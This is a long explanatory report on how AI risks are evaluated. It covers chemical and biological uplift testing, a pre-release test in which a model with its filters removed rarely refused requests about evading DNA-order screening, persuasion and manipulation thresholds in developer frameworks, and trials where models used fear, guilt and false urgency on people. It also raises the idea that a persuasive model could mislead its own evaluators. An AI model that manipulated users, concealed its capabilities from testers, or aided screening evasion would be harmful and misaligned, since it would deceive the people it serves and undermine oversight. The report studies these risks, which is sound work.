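Scale's research lead says DualChem was partly meant to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the test scores a model's answers and involves no novices. The UK institute has run studies with people, but its clearest published result is again in biology. Non-experts who used advanced models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable one than those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did.

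That effect is much larger than any in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices had to complete the laboratory work. The studies differed in other ways too, but a model may help far more with writing a good plan than with carrying it out. The institute also reports that novices using a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often. This doesn't show that the extra use caused the success, because more determined people may have asked more questions.

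A controlled study in chemistry could randomly assign participants to work with or without a model on a harmless product that takes similar skills to make. But the organisers would have to give everyone chemicals, equipment and a safe place to work. That would remove what may be the biggest obstacle for a chemical attacker, so the study would probably overstate how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack. It could still show whether troubleshooting advice makes up for a lack of practical skill, which is the main uncertainty in Aum's case.

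The 2026 International AI Safety Report reaches a similarly limited conclusion about both fields. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help with failed procedures, but how much this adds to real-world risk remains very uncertain because producing such weapons involves practical barriers.

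### Secret questions and outside checks

When evaluators publish a test, anyone can repeat it, find errors in the answer key and score a new model on the day it is released. But the questions might teach an attacker something. Developers may also train on them, either deliberately or because the text is on the web, and later scores would then be too high.

WMDP leaves out sensitive material and asks about closely related knowledge, which made the test safe to publish. A high score on WMDP-Chem therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the omitted material. A low score is more useful because it suggests that the model lacks knowledge it would need for hazardous work.

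Other evaluators keep their questions private. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but publishes the number of questions, the subjects, the experts' scores and the trend. Scale AI keeps DualChem's data private so that models can't have seen it. For an earlier safeguard test called FORTRESS, Scale published 500 of more than 1,010 prompts. Evaluators can compare a model's refusal rates on the public and private prompts. If it refused, say, 95% of the public ones and 70% of the private ones, its developer had probably trained it on the public set.

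Because DualChem is private, outsiders can't tell whether the best model's errors are real mistakes or faults in the official answers, or judge how close the questions come to weapons work. The example Scale's research lead described to FedScoop was about synthesizing a protein, which is as much biology as chemistry.

Without publishing the questions, evaluators could publish each question's estimated difficulty and the share of models that answered it correctly. This would let others see whether scores were near the test's ceiling. Evaluators could also have chemists outside the organisation check the answers in confidence, similar to STREAM's recommendation to show sensitive details to an independent body.

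In a recent biology case, outside testing found a weakness in a model's safeguards before its public release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, including one with almost no biological safeguards. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen conversations, leaving only the model's own refusals as protection. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version rarely refused requests about evading the screening of orders for genetic material, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so ordinary users would have been blocked even without the fix, but the filters would have been the only working layer of protection. SecureBio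 sent its final report four days before the public release. An equivalent check in chemistry would need specialists with the same access and a private set of chemical requests.

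## How thresholds for persuasion and manipulation have been written

Developers agree that safety frameworks should cover chemical weapons, even if few test for them, but they have never agreed on whether to cover persuasion. OpenAI included persuasion in its framework in 2023, with a four-level scale, and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and Anthropic's main policy has never had one.

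### OpenAI's scale of 2023

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) defined persuasion risk as the risk that a model's content would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. The content could be fixed, like an article, or interactive, like a conversation. The category also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

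| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little effect |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing or talk, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The model would help biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scammers, like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
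| High | As effective as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The first three levels depend on what kind of human persuasion the model can replace. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, while a model can produce any persuasive content it is capable of at almost no cost. This makes even average persuasiveness important. Suppose a campaign pays $20 for each doorstep conversation, and one conversation in 50 changes a vote, so each changed vote costs $1,000. If a model is equally persuasive at 10 cents a conversation, each changed vote costs $5. The same budget then pays for 200 times as many conversations, if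 enough people are willing to have them.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can convince almost anyone not just to agree with it but to act against their own interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat, though the definition includes no comparison with humans.

The gap between Medium and High was very wide. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", but presumably meant someone like the leader of a national movement. Such a person also has fame, an organisation and access to the media. A test that compares texts leaves these out, so it is hard to see what experiment could have shown that a model had reached High.

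In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1, an early reasoning model, Medium on its persuasion scale. In one test, OpenAI estimated that the model's replies to posts from a Reddit debating forum were more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of human replies, but the scale gave no way to tell how much more persuasive the model would have to be to reach High. OpenAI's rules then allowed the release of models only if their risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. OpenAI no longer uses the scale, so the o1 rating doesn't show how the company would judge its current models.

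### What replaced the scale

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph of its 2025 framework. It wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not identify the criteria they failed. It named several other ways of dealing with the risk:

- the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, which it cited for its ban on using its products to manipulate political views;
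- limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying;
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations;
- research into how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being;
- work on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), through the standards body C2PA and support for state laws in California and Florida.

Some of these measures address customers who break the rules, while others address the model's own behaviour or the public's ability to recognise AI content. None of them requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, or to delay the release if the result is worrying. Provenance records also do not protect people who know they are talking to a chatbot and are persuaded anyway.

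OpenAI can change these policies without changing the framework, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that these include honesty and human agency, and that the new text calls for models to help users make their own decisions. That comes close to a general rule against manipulation. But OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, so the Model Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models than of how they behave.

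The 2025 framework dropped influence on the public but kept part of the old category under other names. OpenAI mentions social engineering in its Research Category for long-range autonomy, and deception in the one for undermining safeguards. Both entries are about a model that gets past people or systems to reach some other goal, for example by tricking an employee into giving it a password.

### Persuasion and the five criteria

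Because OpenAI did not explain how persuasion failed its criteria, outsiders have to work it out for themselves.

| Criterion | Result for persuasion | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Probably passes | OpenAI's own 2023 text described routes to serious harm through elections, stolen secrets and control of governments |
| Measurable | Disputed | Experiments can measure changes of opinion, but nobody knows how closely these track severe harm |
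| Severe | Disputed | A model at the old Critical level could cause enormous harm, but a manipulated election need not kill anyone |
| Net new | Passes at the top, disputed below | Some people have changed whole countries without AI, but small groups could not do so cheaply, and nobody can persuade almost everyone |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Fails the first half, disputed on the second | Beliefs usually change slowly, and people can often change them back |

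The dispute about severity is partly about what counts as harm. OpenAI's 2025 definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a foreign group used a model to swing a national election, that would not immediately cause any of these. To meet the definition, an analyst would have to argue that the winner then did something disastrous, such as starting a war, and that the model helped cause it.

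OpenAI accepts an indirect argument of this kind for AI self-improvement, which it tracks because faster research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It could accept one for persuasion too, but the effects would be harder to measure. OpenAI can watch its own research speed up, whereas an election's result has many causes and each election happens only once.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical or cyber attack. The comparison with chemistry supports this argument, since a chemical test can represent a step in making a weapon, even if it does so badly. A persuasion test might show that a conversation moved people's opinions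 by 6 points, but there is no agreed way to convert that shift into a number of deaths.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that the last criterion was the only technical ground he could find for the exclusion. He rejected that ground because persuaded people may not want to undo the harm. His objection is strongest when the influence continues. Someone who has one conversation with a model and then goes back to friends, newspapers and rival opinions has a good chance of hearing a correction, but someone who talks to the model every day may take each correction back to it and hear a rebuttal. Whether people can repair the harm therefore depends partly on how they use the model, which a test based on a single conversation can't show.

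### The dispute over the old Critical level

Critics of the removal can cite OpenAI's own description of a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could get a laboratory worker to hand over a dangerous pathogen, or a senior official to reveal military secrets. The harm would be severe under almost any definition, including the one in the 2025 framework.

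Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI could deal with Medium persuasion elsewhere, but he argues that no response by society could cope with the Critical level and that OpenAI should not leave even High to others. He adds that a model at the Critical level could presumably convince the people talking to it that it was not at that level. This would be a problem for testing as well as for the public, because evaluators and company leaders also talk to the model. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the company's argument. The output described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a modest recommendation to make persuasion at least a Research Category, although a chatbot's opinion of its developer's policy is not much evidence.

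Another critic, the technology policy researcher Courtney Radsch, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her objection also matters for how a developer would write a threshold. If a model has little effect on the average adult but a strong effect on lonely teenagers, a test that measures only the average effect on adults would miss the danger.

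Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. The o1 rating lends her concern some support, because the next level up would have blocked a release under the old rules. However, the 2025 framework lets OpenAI release a High model if its safeguards are good enough, so OpenAI did not have to remove persuasion from the framework to release a model rated High for it. If persuasion had stayed, OpenAI would have needed to show that the safeguards worked, which is difficult because so many legitimate tasks call for persuasive text.

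The best reply to the critics is that a threshold would not have helped, even though the Critical level described a severe harm. No test for that level existed, and OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative. It is also unclear whether any person or machine could persuade almost everyone to act against their interests. Staff would have measured ordinary persuasiveness for each release without knowing what it implied about the extreme kind. Investigators who study real influence operations might learn more with the same effort.

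This is a reasonable case for taking persuasion off the tracked list under OpenAI's rules. It doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from the research list, which is for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion, but making it a Research Category would also have committed the company to developing tests.

### What would satisfy Google's manipulation level

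Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025 and wrote that it built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen as people interact with the model, and it must be likely to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google still labels the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

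In Google's threshold, "systematically" suggests an effect that testers can reproduce with different people and subjects, so one dramatic case, such as a user who gave away his savings after talking to a chatbot, would not be enough. "Substantially" refers to the size of the effect, but Google gives no figure. The best evidence would be a randomised trial with several populations, in which people who talked to the model changed by more than an amount the testers had set in advance. Since Google mentions both beliefs and behaviour, the testers would also have to observe what people did. Survey answers would not be enough, because someone might say he will stop taking his medicine and then go on taking it.

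The same average effect can come from very different distributions. If a model shifts opinion by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved 5 points, or one person in 20 may have moved the full 100 while the rest did not move. The first pattern might matter more in a close election, and the second if someone used the model to recruit for a violent group. The word "systematically" seems to fit the first pattern better, although the second could do more harm.

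The result also depends on the comparison group. Google defines "additional" harm relative to a world without generative AI, but manipulators in that world would still have leaflets, advertisements and paid persuaders. Suppose 10% of people take some risky action with no outside contact, 12% after reading a leaflet, 16% after talking to a trained person and 18% after talking to the model. The model's uplift is then 8 percentage points over no contact, 6 over the leaflet and 2 over the trained person. The 2-point figure could understate the danger, because the model can talk to far more people than a trained person can.

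The level refers to "identified high stakes contexts" but doesn't name any. Voting, medical treatment and large financial decisions are obvious candidates. If "identified" means that Google's staff have written a list, they could run a trial in each context on it, but outsiders would need the list to judge the results. A trial in one context may be a poor guide to another, since people who follow a chatbot's advice about films might ignore its advice about surgery.

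High-stakes persuasion is also hard to test, because researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers out of medical treatment they need. They have to use things such as small sums of money or hypothetical decisions instead. A model might look highly persuasive in such a trial because participants have little to lose by agreeing with it.

**Severe scale.** No trial could observe harm on this scale, so an analyst would have to estimate it from smaller effects. Suppose that a model gets 4 more people in 100 to refuse a treatment than older methods of persuasion would, and that one in 1,000 of those who refuse it dies as a result. The expected number of extra deaths is:

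people reached × 0.04 × 0.001

If the model reaches 250,000 people, the estimate is 10 extra deaths. It would have to reach 25 million for the estimate to be 1,000. The trial result is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how many people the manipulator can reach, which depends mostly on how the model is released. A model that helps with a biological weapon is different, because a single successful user might do all the harm.

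Political harm is harder to fit into this formula because the level doesn't specify whether a manipulated election that caused no deaths would count as severe. To show that a model had reached the level, Google would need the trial result and estimates of reach and of the harm from each changed decision. It could publish both estimates even if it kept the test materials private.

Google's wording also seems to leave out people who never interact with the model, whereas OpenAI's 2023 scale covered fixed content as well as conversations. If a group used a model to write a million posts for fake accounts, Google's definition would cover people who argued with those accounts but might not cover those who only read the posts.

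### Slower harm and costly security

Google recommends the same level of security for model weights in all three of its misuse domains, including CBRN. For manipulation, it does not recommend more costly measures that could slow innovation, reasoning that the harm would come more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

The argument is that thieves who copy a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the value of preventing the theft depends on how much damage they could then do. If they use the model for a long influence campaign, social media companies can close the false accounts, journalists can expose the operation, and the public can learn to be more suspicious. Google reasons almost the opposite way about CBRN weapons, because it considers some of those attacks very hard to defend against and relies instead on the limited skill of the likely thieves.

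The argument works well for a long public campaign. Suppose a stolen model reaches 10,000 people a week and investigators need six weeks to find the accounts. By then about 60,000 people will have seen the material, but the investigators can still warn them before an election six months away. If the campaign begins in the week before the vote, the warning comes too late. Private conversations with a chatbot would also be harder for journalists and researchers to find than public posts.

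The argument does not cover manipulation aimed at a few officials, because Google refers only to defences against *large-scale* misuse. It is also weaker for governments, which sponsor many influence operations and some of which could carry out thefts that the recommended security isn't designed to stop. Google admits in its cyber entry that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it relies on automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. In the argument's favour, a state can already pay thousands of people to spread propaganda, so a stolen model might add less to its power than to a small group's.

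Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI also applies to social defences. These defences work only if people are still willing to listen to corrections, and a sufficiently manipulative model might make them unwilling. Google's argument therefore becomes less convincing as models go from just above the threshold to the level OpenAI once called Critical.

### OpenAI's missing tiers and Anthropic's footnote

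Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the EU Code, which made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code required every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The 2023 definition was about how persuasive a model's content was, while this one is mostly about what people might organise with the model's help. The change fits OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release, since investigators can look for coordinated campaigns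 among the company's users.

OpenAI describes three risk tiers for each of the other hazards but none for manipulation, even though it warns that "this risk tier" for manipulation may change substantially. One reason may be that its upper tiers for CBRN and cyber follow the Preparedness Framework, which by 2026 no longer had any levels for persuasion. The old High and Critical definitions for persuasion could have served as a first draft, despite their faults.

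The gap affects how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The company says it reviews the tiers for each category when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. It can do neither for manipulation until it has described a tier.

OpenAI could reconsider persuasion when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework, but the events Constantin cites as reasons for the rewrite have little to do with influence on the public.

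In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explained why it had not included a persuasion threshold. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky and said it was consulting experts, but it believed the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. This position is more cautious than OpenAI's, because Anthropic did not claim that the risk fell outside its policy's scope. But the footnote gave no date for another review and no criteria for sufficient understanding. The July 2026 version still has no persuasion threshold, and Anthropic deals with misuse of this kind in its legal compliance framework.

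### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

These documents use several words for overlapping kinds of influence. Persuasion can mean any attempt to change someone's mind, including by giving good reasons. Manipulation usually means influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example by exploiting fear, loneliness or time pressure. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false.

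Suppose a chatbot tries to sell an investment to a recent widow. If it explains the fees and risks accurately, it persuades her honestly. If it truthfully tells her that the offer ends tonight and keeps returning to her fear of being left without money, it may have manipulated her. If it invents the fund's past returns, it has deceived her. If she buys in all three cases, a test that records only whether she buys would not distinguish them.

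OpenAI's 2023 scale had this problem because it measured how well content persuades. Goldman and Kahn point out that a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous, and mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. On OpenAI's scale, that success would have counted towards a higher risk level just as success at spreading the theories would.

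Honest persuasion and manipulation also use overlapping skills. To argue well and honestly, a model has to identify what the listener believes, which objection matters most to them and which example they will find convincing. All of this is useful to a manipulator, who, unlike an honest persuader, is not limited by the facts.

Testers could use that limit by asking a model to argue for true claims with one group of people and false claims with another. If it moves opinion 12 points towards the true claims and 11 towards the false ones, its success hardly depends on the truth, and it would be very useful for spreading falsehoods. If another model's figures are 12 and 3, most of its persuasive power depends on the claims being true. A test that used only true claims would give both models the same score. The method works only for claims whose truth is settled, and many political arguments are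 about values.

In its Critical level, OpenAI tried to distinguish harmful influence from other influence by referring to a person's "natural interest". But people often act against their narrow interests for good reasons, such as when they donate kidneys, give money to strangers or join armies in wartime. A tester would have to decide which of these choices counted as harmful, and two testers with different politics might disagree.

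A third approach counts manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, flattery or threats. This measures propensity, or how often a model uses the tactics under given instructions, but a model could use them constantly without persuading anyone. A threshold for harmful manipulation needs evidence of both the method and its effect. Google refers to "manipulative capabilities", but the part of its definition that testers can observe is a change in beliefs and behaviour. Unless they also examine how the model produced the change, a model that is very good at honest argument could appear to meet that part of the definition.

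The same difficulty limits safeguards. A filter for chemical weapons can look for particular substances and procedures, but a persuasive paragraph may contain nothing suspicious. An honest op-ed signed by its author could become part of an influence operation if 5,000 false accounts posted the same text as their own.

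## What experiments on AI persuasion can and cannot support

To show that a model has reached Google's manipulation level, testers need evidence that it changes what people believe and do. Several large trials now provide some. In most of them, a short conversation with a chatbot changed people's opinions, and in one the AI did better than world-class debaters. It is harder to infer from a changed survey answer, or a donation of a few pence, that a model could cause harm on the scale that frameworks aim to prevent.

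### Google DeepMind's trial in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the methods behind Google DeepMind's manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each experiment covered one country and one subject (public policy, investment or health).

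Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The question might be whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements was better. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- The control group had no contact with AI and read a set of cards that favoured one side.
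- A second group chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. Its instructions did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- A third group chatted with Gemini under instructions to pursue the hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their views again. Those who had started on the opposite side counted as "switched" if they crossed the middle of the scale. The rest counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the promoted end. Each participant also faced two decisions, one free and one that cost part of a small bonus. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

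The table gives the share of each group that showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts, with odds ratios in brackets. The odds are the number of people who showed the outcome divided by the number who didn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high as with the cards. A dagger marks ratios whose 95% interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no effect.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, not told to manipulate | AI, told to manipulate |
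| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25)† | 15% (1.25)† |
| Investment: switched | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Investment: strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16)† | 20% (1.20)† |
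| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% (0.79)† | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04)† |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05)† | 21% (1.07)† |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% (1.02)† | 11% (1.16)† |

Gemini changed beliefs more than it changed behaviour. On investment, nearly twice as many people switched after talking to it as after reading the cards, but the share who staked their bonus rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points. The petition result is also weaker than it looks because participants saw only a petition that matched their final view. Some of the extra signatures may therefore reflect how many people had already moved to the model's side.

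*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This may be partly because the control cards were already persuasive on health, which left the model less room to improve on them. The health cards took the form of reviews from focus groups and persuaded 46% of opponents to switch, compared with 31% for the policy cards. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may come from its safety training.

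Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer that tested a model only in Britain would have little basis for claims about its effects in India.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

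The researchers measured efficacy (whether people changed) separately from propensity (how often the model used manipulative tactics). Either can occur without the other, and the researchers count even a failed attempt to manipulate someone as a harm, because it tries to bypass that person's judgment. The two also need different remedies, because training a model to stop using manipulative tactics will do little about persuasion that doesn't depend on them.

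To measure propensity, a second language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the listener's surroundings, casting doubt on the listener's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

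On policy, 49% of the group that received over three times as many of these tactics switched, compared with 46% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap should have been much larger if the tactics were what changed minds. The instructions to manipulate did produce more strengthened views on investment and more switching on health. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are unrelated.

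People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. But these tactics were not randomly assigned, so the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a listener was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The count of tactics is also rough. The model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples chosen by experts, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Human experts and laypeople disagreed about many of the same cases, so a better model would solve only part of the problem.

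Gemini had a hidden agenda in both AI groups, so the 8.8% figure doesn't describe how it treats ordinary users. The closest figure for ordinary use is 1.9%, which comes from conversations in which the researchers told Gemini to help a user reach a decision, but a second model played the user.

### What a simulated listener can stand in for

Testing persuasion on simulated listeners is cheap and harms nobody. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, which rated most models yellow for persuasion, allowed for such listeners by defining successful persuasion as a significant shift in "human or model opinions" through dialogue. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports the tests, also says that safety scores in this area were gradually declining among newer models. To the extent that the ratings rest on shifts in other models' opinions, they are weaker evidence of how well the tested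 models persuade people.

In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated listeners when told to manipulate and 22.3% when not, more than double the rates with people. Part of the gap between simulated listeners and people may come from the instructions, because the researchers could push the model harder when no person would read the result. With both kinds of listener, Gemini used these tactics about three times as often when told to manipulate as when not.

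Simulated listeners are useful for studying what the model does, such as whether a new version manipulates more than the last one, whether a safeguard reduces the tactics, or how the model behaves on subjects too dangerous to try on volunteers. They are a poor substitute for studying whether people change what they believe or do. Google DeepMind's researchers set the simulated listeners' resistance in their instructions and told some to tend to accept advice, so when one of those gives way, the result partly reflects its instructions. Simulated listeners also have no savings to lose and no friends to talk them out of a bad decision.

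Evaluators could check a simulation by testing the same models on real people and seeing whether both tests rank the models the same way. Without that check, evaluators don't know what a 10-point change in a simulated opinion implies about a real one.

### Debaters, canvassers and the advantage of speed

The strongest evidence about AI's persuasive skill comes from the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities first released it in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The experiments used leading models from four companies, including versions of Claude and GPT.

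In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was human. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
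| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

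The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. A developer could test a limit on length and speed as a safeguard, although users who want a full answer about politics would notice it.

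The fourth experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. Each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's figure is right, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The difference of 14.7 pence is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

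These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers could not use their voices or faces, and the software stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed the humans. The listeners were paid volunteers. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the human persuaders in the study, and so might a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

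The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the listeners again and got new ratings from 2,782 of them. In this group, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

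### Size, training and accuracy

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), helps explain where persuasive skill comes from. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the roughly 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

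The researchers also trained models to persuade. In the method that worked best, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models tested, but much less to leading commercial models. In a University of Oxford announcement, Hackenburg said the study shows that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

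Model size is therefore a poor guide for setting a threshold, and a test of the released version may understate how persuasive someone could make the model with further training. Testing a chemical capability without removing the model's refusals has a similar problem, but here the attacker adds a skill rather than just removing a safeguard.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

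Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, but none of the eight tactics it counts is simply stating false facts. A model could therefore persuade people with a rapid series of confidently stated errors, without using fear, guilt or false urgency, and receive a low propensity score.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most persuasion research measures opinions, on the assumption that action will follow. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to get participants to sign a real petition under their own names. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

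The versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, these figures don't rule out a moderate relationship, and a rough 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the results for individual strategies also support the conclusion. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for collecting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

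The likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different groups of people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A test that measures changes in belief could miss the second group. If someone used a model to push people who already sympathise with a violent movement into joining it, the model might greatly change their behaviour while hardly changing their beliefs.

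### From a trial to a population

An invented campaign shows what lies between a trial result and an effect on society. A group uses a model to contact 1,000,000 people, and 2% of them, or 20,000, hold a conversation. Afterwards 3 more people in every 100 hold the view that the group wants, and half of those changes last:

lasting changes = 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 300

The 3 points here are a share of people, whereas an average shift of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 could happen without anyone changing sides.

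| What changes in the example | Lasting changes |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 300 |
| The shift doubles from 3 points to 6 | 600 |
| The share that lasts falls from 50% to 14% | 84 |
| The share who hold a conversation falls from 2% to 0.2% | 30 |
| The share who hold a conversation rises from 2% to 20% | 3,000 |
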